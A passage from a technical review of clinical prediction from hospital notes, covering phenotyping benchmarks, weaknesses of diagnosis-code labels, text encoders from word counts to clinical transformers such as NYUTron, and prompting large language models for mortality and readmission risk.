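| Advanced heart disease | 275 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Advanced lung disease | 167 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Chronic neurological disease | 368 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Chronic pain | 321 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Alcohol abuse | 196 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Substance abuse | 155 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Obesity | 126 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Psychiatric disorders | 295 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
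| Depression | 460 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The neural network had a higher F1 than concept extraction for eight of the ten phenotypes. Its lead was largest for obesity, but the test set probably contained only about 25 obese patients, so a few notes could change that result considerably. For chronic pain, the two methods had almost the same F1 but concept extraction had a much higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.73), so which method looks better depends on the measure.

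The phrases that most influenced the network show that it succeeded mostly by finding what a doctor had already written, which is what this task requires. For advanced heart disease, they included "cardiomyopathy, EF 15" and "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis" (the heart's main chamber barely moves), both of which are close to the definition. For depression, some apparently came from lists of diagnoses.

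The model also relied on weaker evidence. It counted phrases about ordinary heart failure and bypass surgery towards advanced heart disease, although they are explicitly insufficient under the definition. These phrases helped because many patients with advanced disease also have a history of heart failure or bypass surgery. For a patient like Mrs Doyle, whose ejection fraction is 35%, they could push the model towards the wrong answer.

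### "Phenotyping" in the MIMIC-III benchmark

The 2017 benchmark from the previous section also has a task called phenotyping, but it has little in common with the one above. Harutyunyan and colleagues took the ICD-9 billing codes of each hospital stay, grouped them into broad disease categories, and kept 25 that are common in intensive care. The model receives the 17 structured variables for the entire ICU stay, but no notes, and gives a probability for each category. The data cover 41,902 ICU stays, of which 6,281 are for testing.

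No clinician checked whether these patients met criteria for the diseases, so the task amounts to recovering billing categories from measurements. The model uses data from the whole ICU stay, so it isn't forecasting. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose this design partly because MIMIC-III doesn't record when each diagnosis was made. A patient who arrived with pneumonia and one who developed it in the second week have the same label.

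The best network had an average AUROC of 0.776 across the 25 categories. It did best on strokes and related conditions (0.909) and worst on ordinary high blood pressure (0.683), which was also the most common category. Its AUROC for heart failure was 0.763. Acute diseases were generally easier to predict than chronic ones, presumably because they affect measurements during the stay more visibly. High blood pressure may be hard to detect when severe illness and drugs change a patient's blood pressure from hour to hour.

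The order of difficulty could be quite different with notes. A simple text search would find "history of hypertension" in an admission note. An AUROC from this benchmark therefore isn't comparable with one from a study of discharge summaries, even if both papers call the task phenotyping and use MIMIC-III.

### Language models for phenotyping

Gehrmann's team needed more than 500 hours to label its notes. A language model can instead work from a written definition, with few or no labelled examples. Researchers still need a reference standard to check the model's answers against, and recent studies have used very different ones.

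**Breathing support.** *SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) used language models small enough to run on one graphics card to sort 159,701 intensive care patients by the breathing support they received. Each phenotype is a treatment or sequence of treatments, such as a ventilator alone or high-flow oxygen followed by a ventilator. The input was mostly structured entries, such as drug names and nurses' chart items, in order of first appearance. The reference labels came from an earlier set of hand-written rules, whose authors had manually checked 5% of the patients they classified.

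The best model, Mistral Small, had an average AUROC of 0.853 for patients with one type of support or none, but only 0.604 for those with two types in sequence. It found fewer than 3% of the patients who went from high-flow oxygen to a ventilator. Pungitore and colleagues suspect that identifying the treatments and working out their order in one step was too complex for these models.

Even a good AUROC here can hide many false positives. The model gave categories without probabilities, so each AUROC is the average of sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and specificity (the share of other patients correctly excluded). For "ventilator only" the AUROC was 0.881, yet the model put 33,537 patients in this group, while the rules put 16,736 there. The published sensitivity implies that only about 45% of the patients the model selected matched the rules, so a study group selected this way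 would contain more wrong patients than right ones, unless the rules themselves were often mistaken.

Rare diseases are harder to phenotype because billing codes describe many of them poorly. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (Shyr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RARE-PHENIX, a system that uses a language model to find abnormal features in the notes, converts them to terms from a standard vocabulary, and ranks the terms by how much they would help with a diagnosis. The researchers trained it on data from 2,671 patients at 11 sites of the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, then tested it on 143 patients with 16,357 notes from a different hospital.

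The reference was the list of features that the network's clinicians had compiled for each patient. The system scored about 0.70 for similarity to these lists, and PhenoBERT, an older neural network, scored about 0.58. The test used only notes from before the network's evaluation began, so the system couldn't copy the specialists' findings.

A review of 271 missed terms attributed only 3% to failures to extract a clearly documented feature. Most of the others were described indirectly in the notes. For example, one note contained "both feet appear to be small" where the clinicians' list had "short foot". Not counting these as extraction failures is generous to the system, since recognising such descriptions is a large part of a phenotyping tool's purpose. Other findings were missing from the notes, so no model could have found them. The false alarms were often terms that were too general,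 or common symptoms such as nausea that clinicians had left out. Some of these were probably true but unhelpful.

In *LLM-MINE*, Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for signs of dementia in MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They had no labelled notes, so they used ICD codes to divide patients into three groups (dementia, mild cognitive impairment, and no cognitive impairment) and tested whether the signs were more common in the impaired groups. Most were, and the differences were statistically significant.

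That is weak evidence that the model identified symptoms correctly from the notes. It reported trouble with missed appointments in 976 of 1,000 patients with dementia codes, but also in 799 of 1,000 patients in the group without impairment, and it reported problems remembering recent events in 648 of that second group. Some of these patients may have had dementia that nobody coded, but such high numbers suggest that the model often reported symptoms without good evidence. Comparing the groups would not expose such errors, because the difference between 80% and 98% is still highly significant. A model that reported every memory symptom whenever a note contained the word "dementia" would also produce a significant difference.

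Three people checked the model's answers on 20 notes, but only for a shorter list that didn't include these symptoms. They agreed with all its answers on memory indicators such as repeating things. For family history they agreed with only 60% to 70% of its answers, because the model counted relatives with any disease when the instructions specified dementia. It also counted shrinkage or dead tissue in any organ as a brain finding. Both errors came from applying the definition too broadly. Checking a few dozen notes per phenotype would be enough to find errors this frequent.

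### What a model learns from codes

Diagnosis codes remain the most common labels because hospitals already assign them for every stay. Searle and colleagues checked how complete these codes are by using software to extract diagnoses from the discharge lists in MIMIC-III and comparing them with the assigned codes. They estimated that coders had missed up to 35% of cases for some of the most frequent codes. Two reviewers checked a sample of 1,580 extracted diagnoses that had no matching code and judged that the software had read 88% of them correctly.

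This is not a full audit, and the coder may sometimes have chosen a neighbouring code for the same illness, which the software would have counted as missing. Searle and colleagues estimated that recoding every summary by hand would cost about $316,000 and take two coders more than two years. They also cite two reviews of UK hospitals, one with coding accuracy between 50% and 98% and the other with error rates between 1% and 45.8%. With such wide ranges, an average error rate would be a poor estimate for any particular hospital.

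Laboratory results provide another check on diagnosis codes for conditions that a blood test can define, such as low sodium or acute kidney injury. Patients with the code usually have the abnormal result, but many patients with the abnormal result have no code. One reason is that coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result if no clinician has written it down. Hospitals whose patients have similar test results can also assign the same code at very different rates.

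These omissions affect both training and testing. Suppose 100 patients have heart failure and coders record it for 65 of them, leaving out the rest at random. A model trained on these labels will give a probability of about 0.65 to a patient who certainly has the disease. If another model identifies all 100 patients and nobody else, its precision against the codes will be 0.65 and its F1 0.79. If the omissions were not random, a model could score higher by learning which patients coders tend to skip.

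Researchers who train on codes should test on at least a small set of clinician-reviewed notes. Clinicians in Gehrmann's study took up to ten minutes to label a summary for all ten phenotypes, so two people could each review 200 summaries in about 33 hours. Their labels will not be perfect. In that study, clinicians agreed almost completely on depression but noticeably less on chronic neurological disease, whose definition left more room for judgment.

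Chart review also misses conditions that clinicians didn't notice or write down, just as the codes do. If nobody had scanned Mrs Doyle's heart, her summary would contain no ejection fraction, and a reviewer might have labelled her as free of advanced heart disease. If a model then correctly predicted the disease from her other symptoms, the prediction would count as an error on the test set.

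## Choosing a text encoder: word counts, neural networks and clinical transformers

Once researchers have defined the task and its labels, they need a model that turns a note into a probability. Nearly all such models have an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which combines those numbers into a probability. The models differ mainly in their encoders. Some encoders ignore word order, and some learn from millions of other documents before they are trained on the task.

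### Word counts and logistic regression

The simplest encoder, called "bag of words", counts how often each word occurs in the note and ignores word order. Common words would dominate the raw counts, so researchers usually multiply each count by ln(N/d), where N is the number of training notes and d is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every note gets a value of zero. If 1,000 of 10,000 training notes contain "pneumonia" and Mrs Doyle's admission note contains it twice, its value is 2 × ln 10, about 4.6. If 2,500 contain "diabetes" and hers contains it once, its value is ln 4, about 1.4.

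Logistic regression multiplies each value x by a learned weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum z to a probability p:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for "pneumonia" and 0.1 for "diabetes", the constant is −2.5, and all other words have a weight of zero. Then z is −1.44 and Mrs Doyle's predicted probability of death is 0.19.

Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong the probabilities are. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. For a patient with label y (1 for death, 0 for survival), it is:

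loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Mrs Doyle survived, so her loss is −ln 0.81, or 0.21. If she had died, it would have been −ln 0.19, or 1.66. A patient who dies after the model predicted a 0.01 probability of death adds 4.6, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Neural networks usually minimise the same loss, with one term per code when they predict diagnoses.

Because deaths are rare, many teams weight them more heavily in the training loss. This tends to push the predicted probabilities far above the actual death rate. On the 30-day dataset, Mu and Chen gave each death about 27 times the weight of a survival, and the probabilities from one of their standard networks differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 39 percentage points. A hospital would have to recalibrate such a model before using its output as a risk estimate.

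A word-count model trains in minutes on an ordinary computer, and a doctor can look up the weight of every word. Its weakness is that the word "pneumonia" counts the same in "no sign of pneumonia" as in a confirmed diagnosis.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

The first neural networks for clinical notes were designed to use word order. They started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of perhaps 200 numbers. Training on a large body of text gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, so "breathlessness" ends up close to "dyspnoea", the medical term for it.

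A convolutional network moves a set of filters along the text. Each filter multiplies the embeddings of a few neighbouring words by learned weights and gives a high number for certain phrases, such as "no chest pain". *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* (Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) applied one such layer to the words of each sentence and another to the sentences. It reported improvements over earlier methods, especially for deaths after discharge.

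A recurrent network processes its input in order and keeps a running summary, which it updates at each step. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (2019) combines the two types for MIMIC-III:

1. It cuts or pads each note to 500 words and replaces the words with embeddings.
2. Three convolutional layers, each with 200 filters that span three words, process each note separately.
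3. Averaging the results over the whole note gives one list of numbers per note.
4. A recurrent layer goes through these lists in the order of the notes' timestamps and produces one list for the patient.
5. A classifier turns that list into a probability of death in the hospital.

The AUROC was 0.836 with notes from the first 12 hours in intensive care, 0.868 with 24 hours and 0.889 with 48 hours. The average number of notes per patient rose from 3.5 at 12 hours to 9.3 at 48 hours. However, the study excluded everyone who died within 72 hours, and staff cannot know at hour 12 which patients those will be.

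These networks often failed to beat word counts. *Improving Hospital Mortality Prediction with Medical Named Entities and Multimodal Learning* (2018) reports that, in a 2018 comparison by Boag and colleagues, word counts and word embeddings predicted in-hospital mortality about equally well, and both beat a recurrent network. In *Early Prediction of Mortality in Critical Care Setting in Sepsis Patients* (2021), a convolutional network did worse than word-count models, possibly because the notes were long. Convolutional and recurrent networks are now mainly of historical interest as complete models, but a recurrent layer is still a reasonable way to combine many notes.

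### Transformers and self-attention

Most text encoders since 2018 have been transformers, and most clinical encoders build on one of them, BERT. BERT first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then represents each token as the sum of two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Twelve layers then adjust each token's vector according to the other tokens in the text.

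The adjustment relies on self-attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.

- **QKᵀ** compares every query with every key. A high number means that the second token is relevant to the first.
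- **√d**, where d is the length of a key, scales the numbers down. Without it, long vectors would produce such large numbers that nearly all the weight would go to one token.
- **softmax** turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.
- **V** supplies the content. Each token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values.

In the phrase "denies chest pain", the scaled numbers for "pain" might be 2 with "denies", 1 with "chest" and 0 with itself. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "pain" consists mostly of the value for "denies". Later layers can therefore treat this pain differently from pain that the patient reports. BERT has 12 such mechanisms in each layer, 144 in all, and each can learn a different kind of relation.

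For classification, the model places a special marker before the text. After the last layer, the marker's vector contains information from the whole input. A classifier then converts this vector to a probability with the same sigmoid formula as logistic regression. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier and usually the encoder too.

Self-attention lets a transformer learn negation but doesn't guarantee that it will. Van Aken and colleagues report that when doctors reviewed 20 predictions by CORe, a transformer for outcome prediction, they found cases where it interpreted "abstinent from alcohol" as alcohol dependence. CORe also didn't raise its predicted risk of death for a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C). Researchers who need vital signs should probably supply them as structured data as well.

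### Pretraining on medical text and on outcomes

A transformer has too many weights to learn medical language from a few thousand labelled notes. Pretraining solves this by using unlabelled text. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides some tokens, typically 15%, and the network learns to fill them in. To complete "started on antibiotics for ___", it has to learn which illnesses doctors treat with antibiotics.

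The text used for pretraining matters because clinical notes contain abbreviations and fragments that are rare in books. In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) continued BERT's pretraining on MIMIC-III notes. Their model correctly predicted 86% of hidden tokens in such notes, compared with 50% for the original BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. A different encoder from the same year is also often called ClinicalBERT, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

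CORe adds a pretraining step aimed at outcomes. Van Aken's team started from BioBERT, a version of BERT with further training on biomedical articles, and continued as follows:

1. They divided each document into a part about the patient's state at admission and a part about what happened later. For medical articles, they separated symptoms and risk factors from treatment and prognosis.
2. They drew a passage of 30 to 50 tokens from each part.
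3. In half of the pairs, both passages came from the same document. In the other half, the second came from a different one.
4. The network learned to tell which pairs belonged together.

The network does this better if it has learned that a smoker with sudden chest pain is more likely to get a heart catheter than brain radiotherapy. The training material included 32,721 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III training set, almost 10,000 other clinical documents, 9,335 published case reports, and about 4,100 encyclopaedia articles and sections of medical websites, none of which needed labelling. The team then fine-tuned the network separately for each outcome.

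The table compares models on the 2021 admission task. AUROCs are percentages, as in the original papers, so 84.04 means 0.8404. Van Aken and colleagues added PubMedBERT in their later study of model behaviour, using the same training data.

| Model | Pretraining text | Mortality | Diagnoses | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | None | 79.15 | 75.87 | 65.83 |
| Word embeddings | MIMIC-III notes | 79.94 | 75.16 | 66.78 |
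| Convolutional network | Not stated | 75.50 | 61.18 | 64.49 |
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 81.13 | 82.08 | 70.40 |
| BioBERT | The same, then biomedical articles | 82.55 | 82.81 | 71.59 |
| CORe | The same, then outcome pairs | 84.04 | 83.54 | 72.53 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical articles only | 84.28 | 83.75 | Not tested |

The differences among the last three models are small. Out of 10,000 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, PubMedBERT ranks 24 more correctly than CORe and 173 more than BioBERT. The test set has 9,829 notes, about 1,000 from patients who died, so each mortality AUROC has a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points. Comparing models on the same patients removes part of that error, so PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT may well be real. But a lead of 0.24 points is no reason to choose PubMedBERT over CORe. The difference in how the two models respond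 to a patient's age matters more.

PubMedBERT also matched CORe without any pretraining on outcomes or clinical notes, so CORe's extra step is evidently not the only way to get this improvement. The table omits one encoder with a slightly higher mortality score (84.51) because its pretraining text included the test notes.

Transformers clearly beat the older methods here, but a fairer comparison would probably show a smaller lead. The team tuned the transformers' settings, but limited the word-count model to the top 200 words and reused settings from an earlier study for the convolutional network.

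CORe predicted diagnoses with an AUROC of 87.10 when the admission note already mentioned the illness and 82.35 when it didn't. It must therefore have used indirect evidence as well as explicit mentions.

### Notes longer than the encoder's limit

BERT and its direct descendants accept at most 512 tokens. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so 512 tokens require about 262,000 comparisons and 4,096 tokens require 16.8 million, or 64 times as many. The average MIMIC-III discharge summary has 2,984 tokens (1,435 words), according to *A Comparative Study of Pretrained Language Models for Long Clinical Text* (Li, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023). At that ratio, 512 tokens cover about 250 words.

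**Truncation** keeps the first 512 tokens and discards the rest. CORe truncates its simulated admission notes, which average about 400 words. For many patients, it probably never received the physical examination, which comes late in the note. Truncating Mrs Doyle's discharge summary would almost certainly remove the heart scan from her eighth day.

**Splitting and pooling** uses the whole text. Huang and colleagues divided each patient's notes into n chunks, computed a probability of readmission for each, and combined them:

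p = (max + mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here, max is the highest chunk probability, mean is the average, and c is a constant, which the team set to 2 using the validation set. For three chunks with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.4 and n/c is 1.5. The combined probability is (0.7 + 0.4 × 1.5) / 2.5, or 0.52.

The formula is a weighted average of the maximum and the mean, with a weight of c/(n + c) on the maximum. The maximum matters because one chunk may contain the only relevant fact, such as a plan to discharge a patient who has nobody at home. But with more chunks, one is more likely to get a high probability by chance, so the weight of the maximum falls from 40% with three chunks to 9% with twenty. Huang and colleagues report that this rule did 3% to 8% better than the mean alone.

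On discharge summaries, their model's AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.692 for the original BERT and 0.694 for a recurrent network. On notes from the first one to two days, it was 0.674, compared with 0.648 for word counts. These leads are modest, since results varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs. Pooling is also limited because the encoder processes each chunk separately, so it can't connect a drug in the first chunk with a bleed in the fifth.

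Instead of a fixed formula, Mu and Chen use overlapping chunks and a small network that learns how much weight to give each one.

**Sparse attention** allows longer inputs by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours and a few tokens with the whole text. If each of 4,096 tokens has 512 neighbours, the number of comparisons falls from 16.8 million to about 2.1 million. Li and colleagues used two such designs to build Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird, which they pretrained on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes.

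Both models beat the 512-token encoders on all ten of the team's tasks. Longer input can't be the only reason, because the texts in three of those tasks average between 39 and 119 tokens. Mu and Chen's results are better evidence that the longer limit helps. On the 30-day mortality dataset, Clinical-Longformer had an AUROC of 0.867 with standard fine-tuning, compared with 0.832 for a 512-token clinical encoder.

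Newer encoders accept 8,192 tokens, enough for most discharge summaries. They build on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT in which two-thirds of the attention layers cover only nearby tokens. In *Clinical ModernBERT*, Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) pretrained it further on article abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and descriptions of medical codes. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) used 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical articles and 2.8 billion tokens from 20 clinical datasets, though MIMIC supplied more than 95% of the clinical text.

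Sounack's team tested encoders using 2,270 MIMIC-III notes that experts had labelled for 14 phenotypes. The F1 in the table is an average in which common phenotypes count more.

| Encoder | Token limit | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 512 | 0.266 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | 0.265 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | 0.464 |
| ModernBERT, base size | 8,192 | 0.484 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 0.549 |
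| BioClinical ModernBERT, base size | 8,192 | 0.581 |
| ModernBERT, large size | 8,192 | 0.583 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, large size | 8,192 | 0.608 |

A longer input limit seems to help a lot, since a single sentence anywhere in the note can establish a phenotype. But Clinical-BigBird did no better than BioBERT, so a longer limit isn't enough on its own. Medical pretraining added almost 10 points to the base-size ModernBERT and only 2.5 to the large one, and part of these gains may come from pretraining on the test notes, without their labels.

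The low scores of the 512-token encoders also suggest that truncating notes may hurt performance. The convolutional network that Gehrmann and colleagues trained in 2018 had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.97 on similar phenotypes. The notes and labels differ, so the comparison is rough, but an older network that processes the entire note may be better for phenotyping than a newer one that stops after 250 words.

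### NYUTron: an encoder trained on one hospital group's notes

The most complete test of a clinical encoder comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, where a team published NYUTron in 2023. The team had pretrained the model on 7.25 million of the group's own notes (4.1 billion words), written between 2011 and 2020 about 387,144 patients at four hospitals, and then run it on live discharges.

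The model was a conventional BERT with 109 million weights, 12 layers and a 512-token limit. The team pretrained it by masked language modelling, then fine-tuned it for five tasks, truncating notes that exceeded the limit. For comparison, they trained boosted decision trees on structured data. All the scores in the table come from patients seen after the training period.

| Task | Note | NYUTron's AUROC | Lead over structured model | Inputs of structured model |
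|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | Admission | 0.949 | 0.074 | Age, 11 vital signs and laboratory values, department |
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 | 0.054 | Length of stay, urgency of admission, chronic illness, recent emergency visits |
| Length of stay (four classes) | Admission | 0.787 | 0.123 | 12 items such as age, postcode and type of admission |
| Insurer's initial refusal to pay | Admission | 0.872 | 0.147 | 12 items such as age, insurer and type of provider |
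| Burden of chronic illness (four classes) | Admission | 0.894 | No comparison | None |

The structured models used few variables. The mortality model lacked urine output, level of consciousness and whether the patient was on a ventilator, all of which are important in severity scores. NYUTron's leads therefore show that notes contain more information than these short lists of variables, but not that notes beat a full set of structured data. Its mortality AUROC also can't be compared with CORe's 0.840, because NYUTron's patients came from entire hospitals, where many people have almost no risk of dying and are easy to rank below the severely ill.

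The team studied readmission in the most detail. The AUROC was 0.841 on a random sample from the training period but about 0.80 on later patients. They also asked six physicians to predict readmission from 20 discharge summaries. The median physician found 50% of the readmitted patients and NYUTron found 82%, with the same false alarm rate of 11%. This is weak evidence that the model is better than doctors. Only nine of the 20 patients were not readmitted, so 11% is a single false alarm, and five of the six physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees.

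The prospective run lasted from January to April 2022. Whenever a doctor signed a discharge summary, the system calculated the patient's risk of readmission. The study did not test any intervention based on the predictions. After 3,271 of the 29,286 discharges (11.2%), the patient was readmitted within 30 days. The AUROC was 0.787, almost as high as on the earlier data.

At the chosen threshold of 0.07, NYUTron flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 readmissions, or 82%. But it flagged about 13,100 patients in total, or 45% of everyone who went home, and only 20.6% of those flags were correct. A flagged patient was less than twice as likely to return as the average patient. That accuracy might justify a cheap measure such as a phone call, but not an extra day in the hospital for everyone flagged.

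Physicians then reviewed 100 of the correctly predicted readmissions. They judged that 61 were unplanned and that 27 could have been prevented at discharge. Three of the 27 involved a contagious bowel infection that patients often catch in hospitals. Fifty of the readmissions would have led to a financial penalty under US government rules.

The model's average predicted probability of readmission was 82% for planned readmissions and 32% for unplanned ones. Planned readmissions are easy to predict when the discharge summary includes an instruction such as "return in three weeks for the next round of chemotherapy", but predicting them is less useful because hospital staff already know about them.

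The 27% figure can't be applied to all the readmissions NYUTron found, because the reviewers took 20 cases from each of five departments, half with the highest and half with the lowest predicted probabilities. They didn't review false alarms or missed readmissions. Nobody has shown from this run that acting on the predictions would keep patients out of the hospital, and the NYU team calls for randomised trials.

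### Choosing by data size and budget

With up to about 1,000 labelled notes, word counts or a short structured score are a sensible start for outcomes such as readmission. NYUTron did no better than the four-item structured model with only 100 or 1,000 training examples, and its results varied widely between runs. The results with 2,270 labelled notes suggest that phenotyping needs fewer examples when the note contains the answer. A word-count model is worth training even on larger datasets, because it takes very little compute and provides a baseline for measuring how much a transformer adds.

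Pretraining helps when around 10,000 labelled notes are available. NYUTron reached an AUROC of about 0.75 for readmission with 10,000 examples, while the same network without pretraining needed 100,000. Pretraining on the hospital's own notes also helped when labels were scarce. With 1,000 examples, NYUTron did better than a model pretrained partly on notes from the University of Florida.

With hundreds of thousands of labelled notes, that advantage disappeared, and the Florida model had an AUROC of 0.801 against NYUTron's 0.799. Increasing the number of labelled examples from 10,000 to 392,336 raised NYUTron's AUROC by only about 2 points, so a team with that much data might gain more from correcting its labels than from adding more.

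Pretraining NYUTron took 24 graphics processors three weeks, or about 12,000 processor-hours, while each fine-tuning run took 48 processor-hours. Most hospitals should therefore fine-tune a published encoder, as the NYU team recommends when computing power is limited. For long notes, one of the 8,192-token models is the natural first choice. In Sounack and colleagues' speed tests, the base-size BioClinical ModernBERT processed about 75,000 tokens per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, it could process all 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV in about four hours, if they are as long on average as those in MIMIC-III.

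Hundreds of notes from one patient will exceed even this limit. One option is to encode each note separately and combine the results with a recurrent layer or learned weights, which also preserves the order of events.

The older clinical encoders are still used, including in Mu and Chen's 2026 study, but they now compete with much larger generative models. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) compares fine-tuned models of both types. On an emergency triage task with short, heavily abbreviated ambulance notes, the encoder ModernBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.49 and the generative model DeepSeek-R1 had 0.56, possibly because generative models are trained on much more varied text.

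## Using large language models: prompting or further training

The encoders in the previous section can't predict an outcome until researchers train them on labelled patients. Generative language models such as GPT-5 and Llama are also transformers, but they produce text. In pretraining they learn to predict the next token from all the tokens before it, and further training teaches them to follow written instructions. A doctor can therefore use such a model zero-shot, meaning without collecting any labelled cases, by giving it Mrs Doyle's admission note and asking whether she will die in the hospital.

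Estimating risk with a large language model requires a probability, because a plain "yes" or "no" can't be used to rank patients or be compared with observed death rates. Researchers can ask the model for a number or read the probability it assigns to the answer word. They can also add example patients to the prompt, ask the model to reason before answering, or fine-tune it if they have labels.

### Asking for a number

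The simplest method is to ask the model to write its prediction as a probability between 0 and 1. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. Turtel and colleagues used it on MIMIC-III notes, with 500 test questions about later events in the same admission, such as dialysis, intubation or death. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.795, and gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, had 0.699.

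Numbers obtained this way can rank patients and still be poor probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1994, while giving every question a probability of 24.8% scored 0.1996. The model's probabilities were so far off that its ability to rank barely improved its score. GPT-5 did much better, at 0.146.

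Written numbers are also coarse, because a model that mostly writes round values such as 0.2 or 0.7 gives many patients the same score. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of mortality prediction from vital signs and laboratory results, preferred the probability the model assigns to the answer word, partly because it gives finer-grained scores.

### Reading the probability of the answer word

Before a generative model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can phrase the question so that the next token is the answer, then compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

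score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.68 for Mrs Doyle, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Her score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.68), or 0.15. The method takes little compute because the model has to produce only one token, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

Some commercial services don't provide the probabilities of a model's answers. For GPT-4o, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, instead drew ten answers per patient and used the fraction that were "yes" as the score, so three "yes" answers gave 0.3. This costs ten times as much and allows only eleven different scores, so patients with risks of 1% and 4% would usually both get zero.

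Generative models trained on coded patient timelines use similar counting to estimate risk. As Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains, such a model might simulate 100 possible futures for a patient and report a 60% risk of readmission if 60 of them contain a readmission. The 60% is a share of simulated futures, so researchers still have to check it against what happens to real patients.

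The answer-word score has the same weakness. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to predict death within 90 days of discharge from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of cancer patients. With one wording of the question, the score was above 0.5 for 69% of patients, and with another for 36%, though only 16% died. The wording also affected how well the score ranked patients, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.858. Accuracy was highest with a threshold of 0.998 or above, so a score of 0.9 didn't mean a 90% risk.

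### Giving example patients

Researchers can put a few past patients' notes and outcomes into the prompt before the new patient's note, without changing the model's weights. They can also choose past patients who resemble the new one. Anil and colleagues reported that this raised the AUROC for patients with glioma, a brain tumour, from 0.742 to 0.813 with the larger of two Llama 3 models.

Zhan's team tested which part of the method helps, using a test set of 5,666 records from 11 types of cancer. Each prompt with examples contained five labelled patients, either the five most similar or five chosen at random.

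| Prompt for Qwen3-8B | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Note alone, wording matched to the other prompts | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC. Accuracy rose because the model had predicted far too many deaths without them, and most of the examples were survivors. Always predicting survival would have been 83.6% accurate, better than either prompt with examples. Fitting a threshold to the scores from the note alone gave 86.5% accuracy.

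The similar patients' death rate alone predicted the new patient's outcome with an AUROC of about 0.72. The new patient's own note was a much better predictor, but the model relied on it less when given the examples. In a regression on standardised values, the coefficients for the model's answer were 0.55 on its estimate from the note alone and 0.43 on the number of deaths among the examples. Even when the examples were chosen at random, including more patients who had died raised the predicted risk.

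A better method of finding similar patients recovered about half of the loss in AUROC. The larger Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.871 from the note alone and also did worse with examples. These results show that a study needs to test random examples too, with identically worded prompts, before it can attribute a benefit to the similarity of the examples. They don't refute the glioma study, which used other models, patients and outcomes. Adding five full notes also lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to 16,000 tokens, which raises the cost, and the length itself may have hurt the predictions.

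### Asking for reasoning first

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so that it predicts each step from text that includes the earlier ones. *COPE* (2025) applies this to discharge summaries of stroke patients. Llama 3 8B first writes a clinical rationale, and a second step predicts the patient's 90-day outcome from it. More elaborate prompts made the predictions worse.

The effect can differ between tasks even for the same model. *ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash on MIMIC-IV records. The model received diagnoses, procedures and medicines, converted from codes into names, but no clinical notes. It had to predict death during the next hospital visit and readmission within 15 days.

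| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Deaths found | Survivors correctly identified | Readmissions found | Other patients correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.6% | 0.8% | 94.1% | 44.0% |
| Reasoning first | 83.5% | 58.9% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Reasoning and examples | 82.7% | 64.5% | 99.2% | 2.2% |

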